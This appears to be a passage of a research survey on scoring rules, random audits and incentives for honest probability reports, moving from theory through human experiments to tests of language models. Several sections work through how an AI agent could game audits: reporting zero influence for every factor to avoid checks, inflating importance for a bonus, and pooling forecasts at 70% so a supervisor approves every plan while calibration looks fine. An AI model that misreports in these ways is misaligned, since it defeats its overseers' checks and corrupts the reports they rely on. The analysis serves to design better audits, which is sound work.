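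An agent that cares about its readers can have a more general reason to be honest. Suppose many readers will act on a forecast, their thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent wants their decisions to turn out well. Their total loss from a false report is then proportional to (r − p)², so the agent's concern for them works like a positive weight on the Brier score, even if nobody computes a score, and the honest report is the only best one. The result is weaker with a single reader. If the agent shares the mayor's interests and believes that the probability of rain is 0.6, any report below her threshold of 0.7 keeps the ceremony in the park. The agent has no reason to lead her to a bad decision, but it also has no reason to report 0.6 rather than 0.3.

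The linear model suggests a way to test whether a particular agent values accuracy in any of these ways. If an experimenter offers a side benefit of 0.1 × r and the report moves from a belief proxy of 0.60 to 0.65, the agent is behaving as if w = 1, regardless of what anyone has said about the score. If the report goes straight to 1, w is at most 0.125. The test works only if the agent wants the side benefit and the offer does not also distort the belief proxy.

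## Theory of penalties and random audits

A developer doesn't have to score every forecast to give the score some weight. Suppose it checks a random share e of an agent's reports against the outcomes, pays the Brier score on those and pays nothing on the rest. An agent that cannot tell which reports the developer will check expects e times the usual score from each one. Its expected payoff is therefore

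e × expected score + side benefit

This is the earlier model with w = e. Checking one report in ten creates the same incentive, on average, as scoring every report at a tenth of the value.

### Checking one report in ten

If the developer checks a tenth of the reports, the formula p + b/(2w) gives 1.1 for the agent that believes 0.6 and gains 0.1 × r from its report. The agent therefore reports 1, as it would if nobody checked anything. The developer can correct this by multiplying each checked score by 1/e, where e is the audit rate, so by 10 in this case. This restores the weight to 1 and lowers the best report to 0.65. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build this correction into a payment scheme for language-model agents that compete to have their work used. They prove that it preserves the expected incentive at any audit rate above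 zero.

The correction fails if the agent knows in advance which reports will be audited. It then reports 0.605 on those, where the score has a weight of 10, and 1 on the other nine-tenths, where the weight is zero. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by fixing the audit probability before the reports arrive and choosing which ones to audit afterwards.

### Rare, large payments

At an audit rate of 0.1, the developer checks one report in ten on average. An agent that reports 0.65 receives 8.775 if the developer checks the report and the event happened, 5.775 if the developer checks it and the event did not happen, and nothing if the developer does not check it. The average payment is 0.7575, the same as if the developer scored every report once, but the payments vary far more. Zhou and colleagues show that the variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/e, where e is the audit rate. When they simulated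 payments to groups of six agents at a rate of 0.1, the variance was 15 times its full-audit level in one task and 30 times in another. In more than half of the rounds, the developer audited no agent.

Any limit on payments therefore limits how rarely the developer can check. If the developer can pay at most 2 for a perfect score and checks one report in ten, the weight is 0.2 and the best report is 0.85. To keep the weight at 1 while checking one report in a hundred, it would have to pay 100 for a perfect score.

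Risk aversion weakens rare rewards further. Suppose the earlier agent, whose utility is the square root of its payment, also gets a side benefit of 0.1 × r added directly to that utility. If the developer scores every report, the agent's best report is about 0.64. If the developer scores only a tenth of reports but pays ten times as much for each, the best report rises to about 0.76, because a payment ten times as large is worth only about three times as much to this agent.

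Rare fines work differently because an agent that dislikes risk gives a large fine more than its proportional weight. This strengthens the deterrent, but it also pulls reports toward 0.5, where the largest possible fine is smaller. If the fine is proportional to the squared error and the agent's loss of utility is proportional to the square of the fine, an agent that believes an event has a 0.6 probability does best to report about 0.53, even with no side benefit.

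Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how a cap on fines affects the number of checks when a check reveals the truth exactly. In their example, students grade their own home exams and the teacher can call some of them in to show what they can do. Everyone can have a low grade γ without a check. A student who claims a higher grade t receives it unless the teacher catches a lie, in which case the grade is −ξ, the worst the rules allow. To make lying no better than taking the free grade, the teacher must check a claim of t with probability

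(t − γ) / (t + ξ)

If the free grade is 0.2 and the worst possible grade is zero, the teacher must check 75% of claims of 0.8. The share falls to a third if the worst grade is −1, and to a tenth if it is −5.2. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme that makes honesty optimal and never punishes an honest student can improve on this trade-off between fewer checks and more accurate grades.

### When the report decides what gets checked

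In Meir and colleagues' model, the teacher checks higher claims more often, which does no harm because an honest student loses nothing in a check. But a check affects even an honest forecaster's payoff, because an honest forecast of 0.6 misses by 0.4 if the event happens and by 0.6 if it doesn't.

Suppose that the chance of a check equals the report itself and that the penalty for a checked forecast is its squared error. An agent that believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 if it reports honestly and none if it reports 0. If a checked forecast instead receives a reward of 1 minus the squared error, the agent gains from being checked, and its best report is about 0.94. The two scores differ only by a constant, which wouldn't affect the best report if every report had the same chance of a check. Here a higher report makes a check more likely, so adding the constant gives the agent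 a reason to over-report instead of under-report.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analyse this problem for a language model that explains its own answers. The model states, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each factor in a question influenced its answer. An auditor can check a factor by replacing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. The true influence is the probability that a replacement changes the answer, and the penalty is the squared gap between the report and the observed frequency. If the auditor makes n replacements, the expected penalty for a checked factor is

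(report − influence)² + influence × (1 − influence) / n

The second term is noise, which an honest model also pays.

When an auditor can check only some of the factors, favoring those the model reports as most important rewards under-reporting, even though the score is still proper. Zhang and colleagues let the chance of a check rise in proportion to the reported importance. Any positive report about a factor of intermediate influence then has a negative expected payoff, while a report of zero avoids the check and any penalty. A model can therefore avoid all penalties by reporting zero for every factor.

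This incentive depends on the noise. If replacing a factor always or never changes the answer, the noise term is zero, and an honest report scores the same as silence. This happens in the paper's own example, a hiring question where every factor has an influence of 0 or 1.

Adding a bonus to the model's score for each checked factor that it reported as important leads it to lie in the opposite direction, by claiming influence for factors that have none. When such a factor is checked, the model's score changes by the bonus minus the square of the report. With a bonus of 0.25, any report between 0 and 0.5 therefore raises the score. If the reports for the other factors add up to 1, the report that maximizes the expected score from that factor alone is about 0.27.

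An audit restores honesty if the auditor checks each factor with a fixed positive probability that doesn't depend on the report. A misreport then adds that probability times its squared error to the expected penalty, while the noise adds the same amount whatever the model reports. Each factor's audit probability again works as its score weight, so a factor that the auditor never checks has a weight of zero, however often it checks the others. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) contains a related result for agents who misreport their characteristics to obtain something. It finds that an auditor with a fixed budget should spread its checks evenly over the reports that could be profitable lies, because any other division can only raise the gain from lying.

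### How much a small random share can do

Auditors may want to keep some targeting, so Zhang and colleagues consider a mixed rule that spends a share of the budget evenly over all factors and the rest in proportion to the reports. They prove that honest reporting beats reporting zero for everything once the even share exceeds a threshold, which depends on how influential and how noisy the factors are. In almost all of their test cases, an even share of 10% was enough.

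The theorem compares honesty with only one lie. It does not rule out that a partly distorted report does better than both, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In their simulations, honesty beat every partial distortion they tried once the even share reached 10%, but their formula allows exceptions. Suppose a question has two factors with influences of 0.5 and 1, and the auditor checks one of them with three replacements. The expected penalties, where lower is better, are:

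| Reports for the two factors | No even share | 10% even | 20% even | All even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 (honest) | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 0.45 and 1 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.667 |

With a 10% even share, honesty does better than hiding both factors, as the theorem predicts, but worse than hiding only the first. Hiding the first factor shifts the check towards the second, where noise adds nothing to an honest report's penalty. At 20%, hiding the first factor no longer does better than honesty, but reporting it as 0.45 still does. In this example, some small misreport of this kind does better than honesty until the whole budget is independent of the report, because a small lie shifts the checks in proportion to its size but increases the penalty only in proportion to the square of its size.

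The auditor can remove this remaining incentive by dividing each penalty by the probability that it would check that factor given the reports, so that the probability cancels out on average. Every factor must keep some chance of a check, which the even share guarantees. The same idea appears in decision markets, where forecasters predict the results of several possible actions and only the chosen action produces an outcome to score. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a result by Chen and colleagues that honest forecasts remain optimal if the decision maker chooses at random and gives every action a positive probability, even when those probabilities depend on the final forecast. Forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero. The drawback is again that penalties are rare and large. In the two-factor example with a 10% even share,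 a hidden factor has a 5% chance of a check, so the auditor would have to multiply its penalty by 20.

### Penalising the distance from the truth

All these audits compare a report with an outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers an audit that can detect the lie itself. The chance of failing it grows with the distance between the report and the true probability, which the forecaster is assumed to know, and failure carries a fixed cost c. If the chance grows with the square of the distance, the expected payoff is

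score − c × (r − p)²

Chan proposes making the score a constant, like a fixed salary, so that the report affects only the audit. The agent's single best choice is then to report p. The published score has no weight under this rule, but the audit penalises a lie exactly as a Brier score with weight c would. The audit also shares the Brier score's weakness when the report brings a side benefit. With a benefit of 0.1 × r and c = 1, an agent that believes 0.6 again reports 0.65.

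A constant score has an advantage when forecasts influence events. In the earlier example, a report of r makes the probability 0.3 + 0.5r, so 0.6 is the only honest report. A forecaster rewarded only by the Brier score reports 1. Adding Chan's audit with a penalty of 1 lowers the best report to 0.65, and a penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.61, but no finite penalty lowers it to 0.6. If a constant replaces the Brier score, any positive penalty makes 0.6 the best report, because the forecaster no longer gains from making the event easier to predict. Chan proves that every strictly proper score has this problem in two models of how forecasts influence events, except at some probabilities such as 0.5.

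The audit is the difficult part. Chan has in mind cases such as a financial institution that misreports an economic figure, where investigators can subpoena documents. An outcome alone cannot show whether a forecaster lied, since an event that fails to happen does not prove that 0.8 was a lie or that 0.6 was the truth. For a language model, the auditor would need a proxy for the model's beliefs, and the audit would be only as good as that proxy. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

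### Cancelling the side benefit

Audits and rescaling increase what a forecaster loses by lying. Boutilier's compensation rule instead deducts what the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor can make the deduction after choosing between the park and the banquet hall, so she doesn't have to reveal her threshold beforehand. Because she knows her own decision without waiting for the weather, in a scheme with random audits she would make the deduction every time, and only the score would depend on an audit.

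Forecasters may refuse such terms. If the booking is worth 0.09 and the score weight is 0.1, a forecaster who honestly reports a 75% chance of rain expects a score payment of about 0.081 and a deduction of 0.09, so it expects to owe money. Boutilier's stronger condition for participation requires an honest forecaster to expect at least as much as it would get if the decision maker took the forecaster's favourite decision. Paying the forecaster a large enough fixed fee meets this condition without changing the incentive to be honest, but it can be expensive when the two sides want opposite things.

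The mayor may also misjudge what the booking is worth. Boutilier proves that if the mayor's error is limited, so is the possible gain from lying. But small errors permit fairly large lies. If she deducts 0.08 for a booking worth 0.09, the remaining 0.01 makes lying profitable, at a weight of 1, for any forecaster whose belief is less than 0.1 below the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues add another charge to make such lies less attractive. In their setting, several agents report how likely their contributions are to be relevant, and a platform uses only the highest-rated ones. The platform deducts the benefit of selection and pays an audited proper score. It also credits a selected agent if its contribution turns out to be relevant, and charges it for the loss its presence causes the other agents (a "pivot charge"). The platform calculates this charge from the reports, by working out how much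 value the others would have provided without the agent.

Suppose there is one place, a relevant contribution is worth 1, and a rival reports 0.65. An agent that believes 0.6 can take the place by reporting 0.66. Under compensation alone, this lie worsens the agent's expected Brier score by 0.0036. The pivot charge also deducts 0.65 for displacing the rival, while the agent expects a credit of only 0.60, so it expects to lose another 0.05. This additional loss is proportional to the gap between the rival's report and the agent's belief, rather than to the square of that gap, so it still matters when the gap is small.

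The charge makes lying profitable in fewer cases but does not eliminate the problem. If the platform underestimates the benefit of selection by 0.01, an agent under compensation alone will lie to overcome a gap of almost 0.1. Adding the charge reduces that gap to just under 0.01. Zhou and colleagues prove that any uncompensated benefit still makes lying profitable for agents close enough to the cutoff. They assume that agents are risk-neutral, consider only the current round and receive no benefits from outside the platform.

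The pivot charge cannot replace the proper score. Without the score, an honest report is still among the best choices, but so is every other report that leads to the same selection. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, an agent that believed 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 with the same expected payoff. The platform would select the right contributions but would not learn what the agent believed.

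### What a record of forecasts can show

Published scores can also expose misreporting when nobody has arranged a penalty. The simplest test compares the average report with how often the events happened. If the suspected inflation is 0.1, the reader concludes that the reports are inflated when the frequency falls more than 0.05 below the average report. The earlier detection figures from *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* come from a standard bound for such tests:

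number of outcomes = 2 × ln(1/error rate) / inflation²

With a 5% chance of error in either direction, detecting an inflation of 0.1 takes about 600 outcomes, a quarter of the number for 0.05. The figure of 600 comes from a cautious bound, and a closer calculation for forecasts near 50% gives about 270. Unless the reports are close to 0 or 1, the number of outcomes any test needs grows with the inverse square of the inflation. Both figures assume independent outcomes, so a hundred forecasts about the same election provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. If a developer checks only a tenth of the reports, it needs about 6,000 reports to obtain 600 outcomes.

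Claims of certainty are much easier to expose, because a single failure disproves them. If an agent always reports 1 for events with a probability of 0.9, the chance that every event occurs drops below 5% after 29 events. If the probability is 0.6, it drops below 5% after six. An agent with a linear side benefit and no weight on its score would report 1 every time, so the most extreme misreporting is also the quickest to detect. Misreporting is harder to detect when the agent's score has enough weight to keep its exaggerations small.

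An agent that benefits from being believed has some reason to care about its score, because dishonest forecasts might be detected. This incentive is weak if the agent expects to make only a few dozen forecasts or can start again under a new name.

The test cannot catch lies that leave the agent calibrated, like those of the forecaster who gave the same chance of rain every day. An agent can also use such lies to get plans approved. Suppose half of its plans have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, and a supervisor approves every plan with a reported chance of at least 70%. If the agent reports 70% for all of them, every plan is approved and the agent remains perfectly calibrated. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* warns that ordinary calibration audits miss this kind of pooling. But pooling lowers the average Brier score from 0.83 to 0.79, which a reader could notice by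 comparing the agent's score with that of an equally well-informed forecaster.

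## Experiments with people: unpaid, paid and explained scores

In laboratory experiments and online surveys, unpaid participants often report about as accurately as paid ones, and participants who can see how a proper score determines their pay may misreport more than those who can't. These results fit poorly with two predictions from theory, that people who earn a proper score should state their exact beliefs and that people who earn a flat fee have no reason to state one number rather than another.

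### Does payment improve reports?

*Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared simply asking people for their beliefs, which economists call introspection, with five ways of paying for them. The participants played a two-player game. Their unpaid beliefs were as accurate as the paid ones, and the probabilities they gave to an event and its opposite came equally close to adding up to 1. However, paid beliefs predicted the participant's own behaviour in the game more closely.

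Whether a report predicts the person's behaviour is a better test of honesty than whether it is accurate. If someone plays on one belief and reports another, the report will predict their play poorly, even if it is accurate. But the result could also come from effort, since people who expect to earn something may think harder and form a clearer belief before they act.

*The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments* (Gächter and Renner, 2010) reports experiments in which members of a group repeatedly decided how much to put into a common pot. Participants predicted contributions significantly more accurately when they were paid for accuracy. However, groups paid for their predictions also tended to contribute more than groups that made unpaid predictions or none, so the payment affected the behaviour that participants were predicting. The study measured the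 accuracy of predictions, which does not show whether the unpaid participants were hiding what they believed.

Online studies have mostly found no gain from proper scores. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee and paid rules. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) used induced beliefs, where the experimenters control the information and so know the correct probability. A proper score that pays in chances of winning a prize led to larger errors than unpaid introspection, and took participants more time and effort. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, reports that this happened at all levels of numeracy.

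Paying for accuracy seems to help when the answer takes work. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United States to predict inflation a year ahead. One group earned a flat $6. The other could earn a $10 bonus for a perfect forecast, halved for each percentage point of error. The average forecast was 6.1% in the flat-fee group and 2.7% in the bonus group, which was closer to professional forecasts. The bonus group also rounded less and spent longer on the task. Drobot and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention and effort, not to people revealing forecasts they had withheld.

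In a second part of the experiment, participants divided 100% among ranges of possible inflation, and some earned $10 times the probability they had given to the correct range. This is the improper rule from Neyman's example of Skylar, so someone who cared only about the expected payment would put everything on the most likely range. The paid forecasts were more concentrated. That may be because participants thought more carefully, as Drobot and colleagues believe, but the rule's reward for overconfidence would have the same effect.

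Paying people for accuracy can also lead them to search online for the answer. In the survey experiments in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* (2019), payment improved beliefs about public school spending but not about earnings by type of degree. Simply encouraging people to search online produced very similar results. Those who looked up school spending became better informed, but their earlier answers may have been just as honest.

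### Showing people how the score pays

An experimenter can measure misreporting directly only if they know what the participant believes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, came close to this by telling participants the probability and asking them to report it back. They start from the view that paid methods outperform unpaid ones, citing Trautmann and van de Kuilen among others, although the advantage Trautmann and van de Kuilen found did not extend to accuracy.

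Their main experiments used the binarized scoring rule. Hossain and Okui designed this rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009) so that a forecaster's attitude to risk would not matter. A better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of the payment. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, even a risk-averse forecaster who would shade a report towards 0.5 if the Brier score were paid in dollars.

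In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the red one had been selected, such as 8 in 10. They then reported how likely it was that the selected urn was red. The prize was $8, and the chance of winning it was the Brier score of the report. All participants heard that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances for any report they considered. For a participant who knows that the probability of red is 0.8, the figures are:

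| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The screen showed the two middle columns but not the last one, which participants had to work out for themselves.

People who saw the figures misreported the known probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a group that faced the same payoffs without seeing the figures. Of two further groups, one got a short verbal description of how the computer decided who won, and the other got the figures and a calculator that combined them into an overall chance. Each group had about 60 people.

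| What participants saw | Misreports, all probabilities | When it was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Verbal description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Figures and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Figures | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |

Seeing the figures made little difference when the known probability was 50%. For other probabilities, the main effect was more reports that were too close to 50%, which made up 28.3% of reports with the figures and 5.8% without them. Of the participants who saw the figures, 15% reported the known probability in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who didn't see them.

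Participants could also learn the payoffs from experience. Another group began without the payoff figures but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

All these groups earned the same prize under the same rule, so the differences come from what they were told about the score, not from how much depended on it. People in the group without figures had still been told that honest reporting was in their interest, so we can't infer from their low rate of misreporting what people do when nothing depends on the score.

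### Why the figures made reports worse

As the table shows, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents. Danz and colleagues paid for only one of the three guesses in each of two rounds out of ten, so the false report cost about half a cent on average. It also raised the participant's chance of winning if the urn was blue from 36% to 51%.

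The trade-off looks even better near certainty. Someone who believes 0.99 and reports 0.89 raises the chance of winning in the unlikely case from 2% to 21%, but lowers it in the likely case only from 99.99% to 98.79%. The overall chance of winning again falls by one percentage point. People may not notice a loss this small, or may accept it for a better chance in the unlikely case.

Some participants described this reasoning after the experiment. One had kept to 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Others may have struggled to combine the two chances into one. The calculator helps to separate these explanations. Using the misreporting rates for probabilities other than 50%, Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the misreports to the task itself, since they occurred even without figures. They attribute another 25% to difficulty combining the chances and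 the remaining 37% to something else about the payoffs, such as a wish to hedge. Measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

The same pattern appeared when Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They asked 162 people to choose directly from the scoring rule's pairs of chances of winning, and told them how likely each chance in a pair was to apply. Most people did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. When the probability was 20%, about half chose a pair closer to the centre, and a fifth chose one closer to the nearer extreme. These participants had no belief to misreport, so many people seem to dislike the payoffs that are supposed to reward honesty.

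Few participants seem to have thought of themselves as lying. Among those who saw the figures, 70% agreed that they had always reported their most accurate guess, although far fewer had. The experiment counts any number other than the given probability as a false report, whether the participant was careless or deliberately hedging. When the given probability was not 50%, 40.6% of reports missed it by more than five percentage points.

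The distortion also matters for beliefs that no experimenter can check. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund in which men were more confident than women of winning an addition contest. Without payoff figures, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A researcher with only the second set of reports could have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

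In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original laboratory data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. Their reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it isn't a new experiment. More independent support comes from Banko-Ferran and colleagues, who found that the same kind of score increased errors online.

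### Simpler instructions and other payment rules

The experiment may reveal a problem with the instructions rather than with proper scores. In support of this, participants who were given a verbal description of how the rule worked misreported almost as rarely as those given no description. But Danz and colleagues doubt that many participants could work out the payoffs from the verbal description. People may have been honest because they trusted the statement that honesty would pay. Of the 60 participants who received no details, only one asked for them at the end, although all could have.

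People report more honestly when they don't see the payoffs, but hiding them is an awkward way to defend a theory in which the payoffs are the reason for honesty. Danz and colleagues also tested the ordinary quadratic score, a form of the Brier score, on two online groups of 60. Showing the payoffs raised misreporting from 25.6% to 39.2%, so the problem is not limited to scores that pay in chances of winning.

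Other payment rules replace the squared error with simpler choices. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a participant's reported probability determines whether they bet on the event or take a lottery with a known, randomly drawn chance of winning. Reporting honestly gives them whichever they think is more likely to win. Banko-Ferran and colleagues found that this method also made reports less accurate than unpaid ones, though by less than the binarized score did, and that people with better numerical skills made smaller errors under it.

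Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared two versions of a similar method. In one, participants state a probability. In the other, the "clock" version, the chance offered by a lottery rises step by step until participants prefer the lottery to the bet. The clock version gave more accurate beliefs when enough participants were naive about the rule, partly because it led more people to the best strategy and partly because it didn't record some of the naive answers.

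Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less detail. A researcher could ask which of two events is more likely and pay a dollar if the chosen event happens. Someone who believes that the red urn has a probability of 0.8 then loses 60 cents in expectation by saying blue. Under a Brier score worth a dollar, misreporting that belief by 0.1 would cost only one cent in expectation. But people who believe 0.6 and 0.9 give the same answer to the simpler question. A researcher who needs to know only whether a belief exceeds 0.3 can ask that instead. For a forecaster whose job is to publish exact probabilities, these methods leave out much of what readers want.

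### Telling the truth when lying is free

People can be honest even when no score rewards them for it. The main evidence is *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019), a meta-analysis of 90 studies. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can check the roll, so the report is like a forecast with a side benefit and a score weight of zero. A participant who cared only about money would always report the most profitable number.

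On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If they earned a dollar for each point they reported on a die roll, honest reports would average $3.50 and always reporting a six would earn $6 per roll. Giving up three-quarters of the difference would produce an average of about $4.10. The experimenters can't see individual rolls or tell who lied, but they can measure how much a group lies by comparing its reports with the distribution a fair die would produce.

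Abeler and colleagues tested several explanations with new experiments. The evidence pointed to two motives, a wish to be honest and a wish to be seen as honest. In the earlier model, this means people have a cost of lying that does not depend on w, so their reports don't jump to the maximum when the score has no weight.

The die experiments are a limited guide to how people report forecasts. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six knows that the report is false, but someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 may think of it as caution, as several participants in Danz and colleagues' study did. Reluctance to lie may therefore do more to prevent an invented fact than a slightly altered probability. The die experiments also don't show how people would behave if a false forecast helped a cause they cared about.

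### When a false answer is attractive

In political surveys, respondents can benefit from an answer in ways unrelated to its accuracy. Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as how the economy did under a particular president. If nothing depends on being right, a respondent can use the answer to praise one party or criticise the other.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between the parties' supporters. The payments for "don't know" are especially informative because extra effort or a quick search cannot explain why a respondent would give up the chance to support their party and admit to not knowing the answer. So at least some of the partisan answers people gave without payment were probably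 not what they believed.

In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) likewise found that paying for accuracy reduced partisan differences in what people said about the economy. So did an on-screen message that asked respondents to be accurate but offered no payment. Many respondents may have treated the question as a chance to express an opinion until the message made its purpose clear.

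If reports improve after an experimenter mentions the Brier score, the reason may be only that participants realized the experimenter wants accurate answers. An experiment on the effect of scoring therefore also needs a group that receives only a request for accuracy.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't always stop them from giving convenient answers. In *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue asked participants in a giving experiment how often others gave. People who had given nothing said that giving was rare, and a simple payment for accuracy did not reduce this bias. The payment may have been worth less to them than a flattering comparison with others. They may also have convinced themselves that few people give, in which case they were honestly reporting a mistaken belief.

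When people are paid for accuracy, reporting a higher chance of their own success amounts to placing a larger bet on themselves. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*, found that people like betting on doing well and dislike betting on doing badly. Their paid reports may therefore overstate their confidence, even when the rule is proper for someone who cares only about money.

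### From people to automated forecasters

A slight misreport lowers the expected score only slightly, for machines as well as people, because this follows from the scoring formula. An agent whose calculations are noisy may therefore misreport as people do, but this would need to be tested.

People's reluctance to lie may not carry over to language models. People learn to dislike lying, and they also care about how others see them. A language model might have acquired a similar tendency in training, but the human results are not evidence that it has. An experimenter could test for one with a version of the die game, by giving the model a private random number and a reason to report a higher one, with no check on the answer. The benefit of reporting a higher number would have to motivate the model, since otherwise it would have no reason to lie.

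Reports can move towards 0.5 for reasons other than risk aversion. Risk aversion should not affect reports when the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize, yet people moved towards 0.5 under that kind of payment too. A model that does the same may be risk-averse, may be choosing the answer that scores reasonably well whatever happens, or may have combined the two possible scores incorrectly. Some of Danz and colleagues' participants were attracted by a guaranteed 75% chance of winning, which matches the score that the OpenAI model secured by always answering 0.5 in the game described earlier.

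Another difference is that payment leads people to spend more time on a question, round less and search for information, while an agent may do the same amount of work on every forecast because its developer has fixed its time and tools. If an agent does search more or reason for longer when it expects a score, its forecasts may become more accurate without becoming more honest.

Giving the agent the probability, as Danz and colleagues did for people, removes most of this ambiguity. The agent has nothing to look up, so a report that changes with the payoffs is unlikely to reflect new information. A model might copy the number from its prompt, but copying won't work if it must also update the probability, as participants in the urn experiment did after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. Suppose the red urn has a prior probability of 0.3, and four of its five balls are red, compared with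 two of five in the blue urn. After one red ball is drawn, the correct probability that the red urn was selected is about 0.46, which appears nowhere in the instructions. People rarely calculated such answers exactly, so their arithmetic errors are hard to distinguish from misreports. If a model calculates the answer correctly when no score is mentioned, an experimenter can add the payoffs and see whether the answer changes.

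## Experiments that tell a language model how it will be scored

The simplest way to test how a score affects a language model is to describe a scoring rule in the prompt and change nothing else. Nobody pays, penalises or retrains the model based on the result, so the score has no consequence, although the model may not have that information. Any change in its reports is therefore due to the wording of the prompt.

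Many evaluations don't tell the model how it will be scored. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. They write that the Brier score gives models an incentive to report truthfully, but their prompt never mentions it. On a scale where a perfect forecast earns 1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged about 0.90 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 0.63. A model that guessed at random and always reported 25% would average 0.81, and five of the 15 scored lower. The incentive can't explain these differences, because the prompt didn't tell the models about the score.

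However, the wording of the prompt may have affected the reports. It defined 25 as a random guess among the four options. On questions that only someone at a particular place and time could answer, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, the better models tended to report 25% even though they were right more often than that. This may have been their actual estimate, or they may have copied the number from the prompt.

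### Announcing a squared-error score

Yamin and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models gave when they were and weren't told how they would be scored. They tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 cases, and each model answered every case five times. The ordinary prompt described a patient and asked for the probability of the condition. The other prompt added that the estimate would be scored by its squared difference from the true outcome, and asked for the model's best estimate.

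The table gives averages over the four tasks. The middle column is the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeated runs of the ordinary prompt. The last column is the typical difference (the root mean square) between its answers to the two prompts.

| Model | Variation under the ordinary prompt | Difference between the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
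| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, announcing the score changed the answers no more than repeating the question did. Llama's answers changed much more. On the diabetes task, they varied by 0.040 across repeats of the ordinary prompt but differed by 0.252 between that prompt and the one announcing the score.

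The two columns are only roughly comparable. Two independent answers to the same prompt would typically differ by about 1.4 times the standard deviation, or 0.13 for GPT-5 at high reasoning. The difference between the prompts was about half that, so the paired answers probably shared some of their random variation. Llama's difference of 0.218 is well above the 0.136 expected by chance from the same calculation.

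Even so, a small effect could be hidden in these figures. If chance alone produced a typical difference of 0.127, and the announcement also raised every report by 0.05, the typical difference would rise only to 0.137. Averaging the changes with their signs, so that increases and decreases cancel, would reveal such a shift much more clearly. It would also show whether Llama's reports moved up, down or towards 0.5. The typical difference doesn't show direction, so we can't tell whether Llama's reports became more honest, more accurate or neither.

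Llama may also have responded to the request for its best estimate rather than to the score. In the political surveys described earlier, a request for accuracy was enough to change people's answers. Yamin and colleagues did not compare the prompt that announced the score with one that only asked for a best estimate.

Neither prompt gave the models a reason to overstate or understate a diagnosis. A model that already reported its beliefs would have had nothing to correct when told how it would be scored.

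### Comparing reports with decisions

Yamin and colleagues' comparison of models' reported probabilities with their decisions gives further evidence about whether the reports were honest. They asked each model whether it could decide if a patient had the condition, and what it would decide if it had to. They classed the answers as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or deferring, then tested whether the reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind these decisions.

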